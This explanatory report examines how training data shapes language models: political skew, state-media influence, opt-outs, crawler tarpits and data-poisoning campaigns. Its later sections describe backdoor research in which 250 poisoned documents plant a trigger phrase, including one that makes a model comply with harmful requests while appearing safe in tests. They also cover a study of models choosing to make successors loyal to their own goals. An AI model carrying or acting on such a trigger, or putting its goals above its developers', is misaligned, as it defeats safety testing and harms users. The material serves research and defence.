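Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit discussions. They first removed anything that a classifier marked as hateful, because they wanted to measure the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

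The researchers measured the result with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another program judged whether each reply agreed with the statement.

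Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic one, while news moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

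The slant also affected practical tasks. When the researchers trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the version already trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hatred of Black people and 85.1 on hatred of white people. The version already trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. Versions trained on left-leaning text were also stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media, while those trained on right-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from left-leaning media.

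So a model can pick up a political slant from its training text. But each of these models trained on only one kind of text, whereas the hyperpartisan share of FineWeb rose by only about three percentage points. If training on partisan news alone moves a model by less than one point on a 20-point scale, the effect of such a small change in the mix might well be undetectable. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are also much smaller than current models, and neither had post-training.

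### The political mix of recent training data

Another approach is to compare the opinions in a dataset with those of a model trained on it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this for three families of models with public training data. They sampled 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting anything non-political as neutral.

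| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last stage of pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Sample answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

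Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones throughout the training data, and by the widest margin in the post-training data. The true imbalance may be larger, because the sorting missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions, and worked out each model's position on eight policy areas such as migration and welfare. On average, the models' positions had a correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on only eight policy areas and the four pretraining datasets agree with each other even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also say that the correlation doesn't establish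 a cause.

The datasets all lean the same way on every policy area and differ only in how strongly, even though their developers filtered them quite differently. Refusals to supply data are therefore unlikely to reverse the lean.

Blocking could even weaken the data's left-leaning skew. If the political text in Dolma 3 disappeared at the rates at which rated news outlets blocked GPTBot (19.6% on the left and 4.1% on the right), its ratio of left to right would fall from 1.77 to 1.48. If sites instead refused at the rates found for partisan audiences (7.3% on the left and 7.0% on the right), the ratio would stay at 1.76. The effect is hard to guess because much political writing is on blogs and campaign sites that nobody has rated. It is also risky to predict from block rates alone which way a model's opinions would move, because a dataset can lose neutral journalism while becoming more balanced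 between left and right.

### Text about AI itself

The best controlled evidence on pretraining comes from a study of a different subject, whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much science fiction and safety research about AI behaving badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with those about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and repeated other documents to replace them. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

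The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or to its own. Some scenarios came from articles, and the machine-written documents covered similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and no documents were written to match them. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

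| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the worst-scoring models were closer to choosing at random than to consistently misbehaving. Still, the filter changed the model's choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, slightly more than the 8% that opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu. Losing that much text can therefore change how a model behaves, at least when the loss covers nearly everything on one subject. Refusals instead remove some of the text on many subjects, and the remaining text still covers them.

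All four models then went through the same post-training. When given an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with extra good examples chose badly 9% of the time on the article scenarios, against 34% for the ordinary one. The model with extra bad examples also chose badly less often than the ordinary one, although it had done so more often before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already seen a lot of it. If so, nobody can predict a finished model's behaviour from its pretraining data alone. The researchers trained only one model of each kind and left out the reinforcement learning that the largest companies now use.

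### When post-training amplifies an imbalance

Feedback data can also be skewed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including more of one group's opinions than another's. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree: 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide people by education and 104 that divide them by religion. For each pair of groups, they made 11 datasets, raising the share of examples with one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

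They then trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates sample answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, it produces several answers and learns from the ones that score best. Every model began with fine-tuning. Some stopped there, and others went on to DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. The researchers scored the results as follows:

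```
agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)
```

A score of 0.5 means the model's answers favor neither group. If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model's score is 0.85, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

On questions that the training data covered in different words, all five sequences of training methods amplified the imbalance. The effect remained when the researchers counted the probabilities of all the answers, so it can't be due only to models always giving their most likely answer, which would turn a 70% majority into near unanimity. It also remained when they mixed in ordinary tasks and when they started from models that had already been through post-training. Sequences ending in GRPO amplified the least, and those ending in fine-tuning or DPO the most. When models wrote out their reasoning before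 answering, their scores stayed close to the actual mix in the data.

The preference also spread to questions that the training data did not cover. This effect was smaller, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. A group missing from feedback on one subject may therefore lose influence on other subjects.

Removing a preference was sometimes harder than creating it. The researchers prepared 11 versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and tried to bring each back to 0.5. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset worked for every version. DPO on balanced data changed the models little, and the most partisan ones needed data in which the other party's answers were a clear majority. For some models, no mix of opinions restored the balance when the training sequence included GRPO. Developers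 therefore face a trade-off, because the methods that correct a preference most predictably are among those that amplify an imbalance most.

An apparently corrected model may also keep traces of its earlier preference, so two models with the same score can respond very differently to further changes. Some models had learned one party's answers first and the other's later. When the researchers scaled down the changes from the last stage of training, an average of 21% to 59% of these models' answers switched back, depending on the direction of the change and the number of stages. The average was at most 6% for models that had favoured the same party throughout.

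Finally, the preferences passed from one model to another. The researchers had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering word puzzles, exams and school mathematics, and trained smaller "student" models on the answers. None of the sets was an opinion survey. In every combination they tried, a student leaned further towards its teacher's side than a student of the opposite teacher did. Developers who replace withheld text with another model's output may also import that model's values.

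These experiments used direct answers to survey questions, but ordinary feedback is rarely that explicit. Someone who gives a recipe a thumbs-up, for example, reveals little about their views on gun control. Liu and colleagues also treated each group's majority answer as the opinion of the whole group, which ignores disagreement within it.

### Whose preferences the feedback records

Developers often train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of answers, then use it in place of people to score a chatbot's replies. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 US survey questions and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. On a second dataset of conversations, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the reward models, where 1 is perfect. But the models' rankings of which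 groups they favoured were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.67.

The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is surprising because researchers have often found that chatbots express liberal views. This may be partly because a reward model with no strong preferences gives every answer a similar score, which would resemble the group whose members disagree most. Yang also told the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, but this made little difference and often worsened the match. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and companies' own reward models may be quite different.

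Refusal can skew this stage too, because people who switch off training on their chats remove their ratings as well as their words. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's users want it to be cautious about surveillance, and half of them refuse training while everyone else allows it. Their share of the feedback falls from 40% to 25%. If post-training then amplifies the imbalance, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers will match their preference less than 25% of the time. No one outside the companies knows whether privacy-minded users reward different answers than other users do. Paid annotators may also outweigh ordinary users in the final data.

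### How developers can offset a skew

A developer that notices a skew can filter out text it considers harmful. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes filtering Russian-language data by topic, on the grounds that Russian state media suppress whatever contradicts the official account. A developer can also reweight its sources, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose.

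Adding text may work better than removing it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding machine-written documents that made up 1% of the data had more effect than filtering out 9% of it. Adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Scores on general tests fell by two to four points. A company can do this without negotiating with any publisher, which weakens the bargaining position of people who hope that a skewed model will force developers to negotiate with them.

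Written rules are another remedy. OpenAI's published Model Spec and Anthropic's published constitution describe how their models should behave, and both companies train their models to follow them. A rule against volunteering opinions on abortion could keep most users from noticing a slant from the pretraining data, but the slant might still affect less obvious things, such as which facts the model mentions first.

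Each remedy requires somebody to decide on the right mix or the right answer. Ceron and colleagues doubt that real neutrality is possible, and ask developers to document their data instead of aiming for equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents. Restoring the proportions of 2020 would be no more neutral, because nobody chose those either. When publishers withdraw and a developer corrects for their absence, the developer's judgement replaces theirs. This may produce a fairer model than uncorrected web data would, but the public has little say in it. In 2025, xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

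### Governments and campaigners who fill the gap

Unlike newspapers, which have a reason to charge for their text, a government that wants to persuade people has a reason to give its text away. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset made from Common Crawl, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with that news, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocks official sites would miss most of them.

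To test the effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on scripted news and then gave it standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy. A slant can therefore survive at least basic post-training, although this model was probably easier to influence because it had seen little Chinese before.

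Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language each question was asked in, and picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models were more favourable to the government in that language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Messing, one of the study's authors, found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than older ones did. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe a commercial model trained without state media, so the case that state media influences commercial models rests on several kinds of indirect evidence.

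Refusals could add to this skew, especially in smaller languages, though none of this evidence measures their effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. If a fifth of all other Uyghur text were withheld and all the state media text remained, that share would rise to 21.3%.

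Some organisations now deliberately write for chatbots. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a pro-Russian network of more than 190 websites, known as Pravda. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into training data than to reach human readers. Investigators call this "LLM grooming". The number of articles published doesn't show how many passed developers' filters, which remove duplicates.

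A campaign on behalf of Israel was smaller and seems better suited to retrieval. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) describes a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, whose content came from a public relations firm working for Israel. The site discloses its affiliations but names no researchers. It published 124 reports (over 560,000 words) in nine days and included a file meant to make them easier for language models to read.

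Those reports come to perhaps 750,000 tokens, about 0.0004% of one 170-billion-token FineWeb release. In training, they would probably matter only on subjects that few others write about. In retrieval, a single page can shape an answer if it fits the question, and it has less competition if newspapers have barred the chatbot's agent. That influence ends when the search system stops returning the page. Refusals should skew retrieval less than training, because fewer site owners refuse it. In September 2025, 6.5% of the million most visited sites barred ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's retrieval agent, and 10.6% barred GPTBot, its training crawler. Novak doesn't show that the reports changed any chatbot's answers.

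### Writing for AI or staying out

If interested parties are supplying text, people who withdraw theirs may be giving those parties more influence over models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people who write online help decide what future models will be like, and that people who don't are giving up their say. The economist Tyler Cowen also encourages writing with AI readers in mind, and has said he does so himself.

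The experiments support this more for groups than for individuals. A prolific blogger might publish a million words, or about one in every 11 million tokens of Apertus's training data. On a subject that few people write about, the blogger could supply much of what a model learns. But a model can learn to describe a view accurately without adopting it. Pretraining exposes it to thousands of conflicting views, and post-training strongly influences which one it presents as its own. Writing about one's values is therefore more likely to teach a model to describe them accurately than to make it adopt them.

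Others object that being included in a dataset without consent isn't representation. One prominent objector is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases, and collected around 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition for the language, and turned down a company that wanted to buy them. Te Hiku regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner, and licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. Its leaders compare taking data to taking land, and fear that outside companies will sell the language back to the people whose parents were punished for speaking it.

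The dispute is partly about what representation means. Gwern and Cowen treat it as influence, since a model trained on someone's work is more likely to reflect it. Te Hiku holds that it also requires authority over how the system is used, which no amount of text provides. A speech recogniser that transcribes Māori perfectly could still be used for purposes that Māori speakers reject.

Te Hiku could withhold only the recordings it held. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition system, on web audio that included more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku's staff criticised the company for it. Withholding data also disadvantages Māori speakers who use commercial chatbots and want them to work well in their language. Te Hiku reduced this disadvantage by building its own tools, but that took funding, technical staff and the trust of thousands of volunteers, and few communities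 that refuse have all of these.

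## 2025 and 2026: Poisoning text and code as protest

Some opponents of AI would rather spoil data than withhold it. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) gave the example of AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement a person sees to confuse Google. Nightshade later applied a similar idea to pictures, and from 2025 programmers built tools that apply it to text and code. Some of these programmers want to protect a single website, while others want to damage AI in general, which would take far more poisoned data.

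### A maze for crawlers

In January 2025 a programmer who goes by Aaron B released Nepenthes, a free program named after a carnivorous pitcher plant. It is a crawler tarpit, a part of a website that generates slow-loading pages linking only to more such pages, so a crawler that follows every link keeps downloading nonsense. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, site owners can use it defensively, to make crawlers unlikely to find their real pages, or offensively, to waste an AI company's resources. Aaron B's website carried a warning in capital letters that the code was deliberately malicious.

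Aaron B called the program "sort of an art work" and an expression of rage, and told 404 Media that boycotts and voting were no longer enough. On a discussion site, someone claiming to run an AI company replied that crawlers could easily avoid such a trap. Aaron B answered that the access logs had several million lines and that even Google's crawler had been caught in it.

Both may be right, because a crawler can enter a maze without spending much time there. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar tarpit called Iocaine on their own computers and sent a crawler into it. The crawler finished an ordinary site of matching design after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and it still had 5,053 left to fetch when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Such a crawl ends only when it reaches a limit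 set by the crawler's operator, but a limit is easy to set.

A tarpit can therefore protect a website without affecting any model, since a crawler that gives up has still missed the real pages. United Nations University's *Beyond robot.txt* suggests that tarpits could also lead to model collapse, in which models deteriorate from training on machine-made text. That is untested, and the three public filtering systems that Zhang and colleagues tried each removed more than 93% of the pages they generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine. Pages from a tarpit that a blogger had built independently got past two of the systems much more often.

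### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is meant to harm the models themselves. It produces text and code that look normal but contain errors, and participating website owners serve it to AI crawlers. On the project's website, its members say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told *The Register* that regulation could not stop a technology already available worldwide, and described the project as a weapon. *Futurism* repeats the insider's claim that the members work for major US AI companies.

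Poison Fountain isn't a data strike in the usual sense, because it makes no demand that a developer could meet. Its supporters want the models not to work, so no licence fee would satisfy them.

Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output by hand and found a defect in 68% of them. Some of the code did the opposite of what it should, and one sports report described a game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The project's developer wrote more than half of the posts and nearly a quarter of the comments in its subreddit. Most other participants promoted, discussed or questioned the service, so the project seems to depend on very few people.

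Another subreddit, r/poisonai, is much larger. It opened in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Its members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. Many may be there for the jokes. Reddit told the trade publication AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire.

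To find out how common poisoning is, Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from November 2022 to June 2026 in 25 subreddits about AI. They searched the posts for the names of known tools and actions, then used a language model to pick out 3,312 about some action against AI, including detecting AI-written essays and boycotting companies. Only 151 of these, or 4.6%, were about data poisoning.

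That percentage depends heavily on what the researchers counted. They put most posts about Nightshade under image cloaking and left r/poisonai out of their 25 subreddits, so they may have underestimated interest in poisoning. But their search also missed most posts about opting out, and including those would have made poisoning's share smaller. They also counted a post as an action if its author only asked about a tool or discussed it in some detail. Of 465 threads about nine tools, 57 included a claim that somebody was using one.

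### What 250 documents can do

Campaigners often cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They were trying to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase. In this case, the phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

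The backdoor worked in models of all four sizes with 250 documents and in none of them with 100. The table shows the small share of the training data that 250 documents made up, at an average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens (approximate) | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
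| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing from at each step. They considered text noticeably garbled if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, and in these models the increase exceeded 200.

Security researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. If an attack instead takes the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset, larger models are easier to attack than researchers thought.

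But the result doesn't show that 250 documents make a model worse in general. Three academics at Monash University in Australia come close to claiming that it does in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026). They define poisoning as adding misleading, biased or nonsensical content to make a model's output worse, and in the next sentence write that 250 documents could compromise "AI models of any size". The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights. Apertus, the Swiss model that honours opt-outs, trained on nearly 60 times as many tokens as that model.

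The larger problem is that an ordinary user would never notice anything wrong with the poisoned models. Souly and colleagues designed the backdoor to leave all other behavior intact, and the models wrote coherently without the phrase. In a second set of tests, a phrase made an existing model switch from English to German, but the model continued in English when given a phrase that only looked similar.

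So few documents are enough because the phrase hardly ever appears elsewhere in the data, so little contradicts them. The freelancers in Hardt and colleagues' résumé experiment succeeded with an invented character for the same reason. Common facts and programming tasks are harder to poison because the data already contains many correct examples. Suppose a dataset contains a million correct uses of a command and protesters add 250 incorrect ones. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would give the incorrect version a probability of about 0.025%, and a larger dataset with more correct uses would lower that probability further.

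Making a model worse overall would take an enormous amount of text. To supply 1% of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens, protesters would need about 89 million documents of the length used in the experiment. If these documents only replaced useful text, the effect would be like that of a strike that removed 1% of the data, which would hardly affect a model by the Chinchilla formula. False text could do more harm than missing text, especially if it repeated one error many times. But Poison Fountain's errors differ between documents, so they probably don't reinforce each other much.

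Backdoors can also fade. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models further on clean text, the phrase gradually became less effective. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

### What reaching a dataset proves

Poisoned documents get into training data. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for eight public sites that Reddit users had identified as serving the output of tarpits or poisoning services. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

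The tools' own developers ran all three sites. An independent site that had joined Poison Fountain did not appear in Common Crawl, so there is little sign yet of the mass participation that the project calls for. The count of 564 leaves out another 4,353 documents in Common Crawl from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The researchers excluded them because no Reddit post in their data had mentioned those sites.

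Far less reached a finished dataset. Of the three sites, only the Nepenthes maze had pages in Common Crawl early enough to be included in the version of FineWeb the researchers examined. They searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from the maze, which included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

Although 564 is more than 250, it does not show that protesters have passed the number needed to compromise a model. The 250 documents all paired the same phrase with the same response, whereas the 564 came from three unrelated tools and had no common pattern for a model to learn.

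The results for code are more worrying for AI developers. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filter for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. The filter checks the form of the code but not whether it works. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose passed, depending on the filter.

StarCoder2's developers collected files from code repositories, not from Common Crawl, so the test shows what would happen if somebody put the poisoned code in those repositories. The 93.6% figure doesn't mean that this code has reached a model. AI companies keep their filters private, and those filters may be stricter. Code is also easier to check than most prose, because a developer can run it and see whether it does what it should.

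Finding a document in FineWeb proves that a crawler fetched it and a filter kept it. The document does harm only if a developer also trains a model on it, the model learns the error despite the correct examples, and the error survives post-training and appears in answers to real questions. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output they collected, so they have no direct evidence about these later steps. Nobody has shown that Nepenthes or Poison Fountain made a model worse.

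People with other motives can use the same route. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found articles from the pro-Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl. A developer that learns to recognise unreliable sources because of propaganda may well exclude the protesters' pages too. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also read Reddit, where the protesters publicly name the sites involved. Exclusion would satisfy an owner who only wanted to keep a website out of training data, but someone trying to damage the model would have failed.

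### False pages in live search

The best-known successes of "poisoning" probably had nothing to do with training. In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, though Claude did not repeat it. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the story under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). But the chatbots almost certainly found the article through live search, because companies don't collect new data, train a model and release it in a day.

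In the most famous case involving r/poisonai, members invented a story in June 2026 that Donald Trump had died of rabies after JD Vance bit him. DuckDuckGo's search engine then told users that Trump had died. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that this feature scans the web for relevant pages and writes an answer from them, so it could repeat the false story without any model having been trained on it. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) does not separate these two routes and attributes the error to poisoned "training or input data".

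Marketers can do the same thing. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which a planted Reddit comment led a language model to recommend a dating app called SilverPath to divorced men over 50. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that what the poisoners do resembles companies' efforts to get their brands into AI answers (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026).

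Live search is a much easier target than training, but the effect is also easier to undo. DuckDuckGo said that its feature had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the answer without training a new model. Such a hoax can embarrass a company and warn people not to trust AI answers, as Germain intended, but it doesn't make the company's models less capable.

Poisoning AI systems with false stories also has little connection with the grievances behind most refusals to supply data. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, mentions Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a cat in a top hat who spoke Cantonese, according to Google's AI summaries. Wilkowski accepts that tricks like this expose the limits of AI systems, but finds it hard to see them as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text online. Such tricks do not help an illustrator whose clients have switched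 to an image generator, for example.

### Civil disobedience and harm to bystanders

The Monash academics make the most developed case that poisoning can be right even where it is illegal. They argue in Stuff that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if governments let AI companies violate people's privacy, copyright or right to safe work. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". They compare poisoning with the Montgomery bus boycott and with hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes.

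These comparisons don't all support poisoning equally well. The Montgomery boycotters withheld their fares, which makes them more like people who cancel ChatGPT than people who feed it false data. The salt is a better parallel, but it also shows the main objection, since the guests are the ones who drink the salted coffee. The academics acknowledge this difficulty, writing that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is supposed to resist.

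Rawls's theory is also more demanding than the quotation suggests. Rawls held that civil disobedience must be public, appeal to the majority's sense of justice and be done by people willing to accept the legal consequences. The members of r/poisonai act fairly openly, though under pseudonyms. Poison Fountain publishes its aims, but its members stay anonymous, and they hope to damage the technology whether or not they persuade anyone. Rawls's theory does little to justify such sabotage. Someone who believes that AI threatens human survival might justify it as self-defence instead, but would then need to show that poisoning reduces the danger.

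Much of the harm could also fall on people the protest isn't aimed at. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks than commercial chatbots. University researchers and small companies that train on public datasets may also be more exposed than OpenAI, which can afford to clean its data. Poisoning would then hurt the smaller competitors that Vincent and colleagues saw as a source of leverage over large companies.

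Some protesters say they are punishing only crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but Nepenthes and Poison Fountain can also feed poison to crawlers that obey it. Zhang and colleagues found that the Nepenthes site left its maze open to all crawlers, and that Poison Fountain returned generated material even to a crawler asking for its robots.txt file. The protesters' moral position would be stronger if crawlers that obeyed the file came to no harm.

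An individual protester's legal position is unclear. The Monash academics write that criminal penalties may apply under US or UK computer misuse laws, and that interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. The EU's AI Act requires developers to take measures to prevent and detect poisoning. A judge might well distinguish between someone who puts nonsense on their own website and someone who plants faulty code in a shared project that other people depend on, even if both hoped to damage a model.

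Altering data is not suspect in itself. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* announces Silverer, a tool that makes small changes to pictures so that criminals find it harder to turn them into deepfakes or abuse material. Using it to protect a family photograph deceives nobody who looks at the picture. Poison Fountain's fake documentation, however, could mislead a programmer who comes across it, as well as a model.

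### When nobody chooses which behaviour breaks

Poison Fountain's members want to reduce the danger from AI, but whether successful poisoning would do so depends on how it damaged models. A less capable model might be less dangerous. However, a model could also keep its abilities and become less honest, less careful or less willing to refuse harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues showed that poisoned data can break a safety behaviour while leaving the rest of the model apparently unharmed. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of ordinary requests, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger phrase and compliant answers. The model learned to comply when the phrase was present and to refuse otherwise, so a developer that tested it without the phrase would have found it safe. As in the earlier experiments, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples,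 not on their share of the data.

Those researchers chose which behaviour to break and controlled the data used in post-training, which often comes from contractors and is much harder for a protester to reach than the open web. Poison Fountain scatters false facts and faulty code across pretraining data, and its makers can't decide what a model will learn from them. It will most likely have no measurable effect. If it does have one, models might write slightly more bugs or tend to state falsehoods confidently, but no published experiment has tested this.

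Developers are also more likely to repair obvious damage than subtle damage. A company would notice if its new model scored much worse at programming, and could remove the bad data or train the model further. It might miss a rare error that its tests don't cover, such as a faulty security check in one kind of banking program. Only the undetected damage would then reach the public, and in this example it would hurt the bank's customers. The protesters would probably never hear of it either, since companies disclose little about their training data and chatbots make many mistakes that poisoning didn't cause.

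People who want to change how models behave could instead try to teach them something specific, as Tice and colleagues did by adding text about AI systems behaving well. But they controlled the whole dataset and added about 5 billion tokens. That is about 3 million documents at the average length of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, compared with the 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl.

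## 2023 to 2026: Whether AI companies obey opt-outs

Tests on real websites partly support the claim, common among people who trap or poison crawlers, that AI companies ignore robots.txt. Some do, but the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data obeyed the file when researchers tested them. Even when crawlers obey it, a page can reach a model in several ways that robots.txt does not affect.

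### Which crawlers obeyed

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested on their own websites which AI crawlers respected robots.txt. They started with a list of 24 names. Three, including Google-Extended, do not belong to any crawler and exist only for site owners to list in robots.txt. Another 13 belong to crawlers that never visited the test sites. The table shows the other eight.

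| Crawler | Operator | Purpose | Had the operator promised to obey? | Did it obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | Yes | Yes |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | Yes | Yes |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Public archive | Yes | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training | No promise found | Yes |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | AI search | Yes | Yes |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | Yes | Yes |
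| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Users' requests | Yes | Yes |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | No promise found | No |

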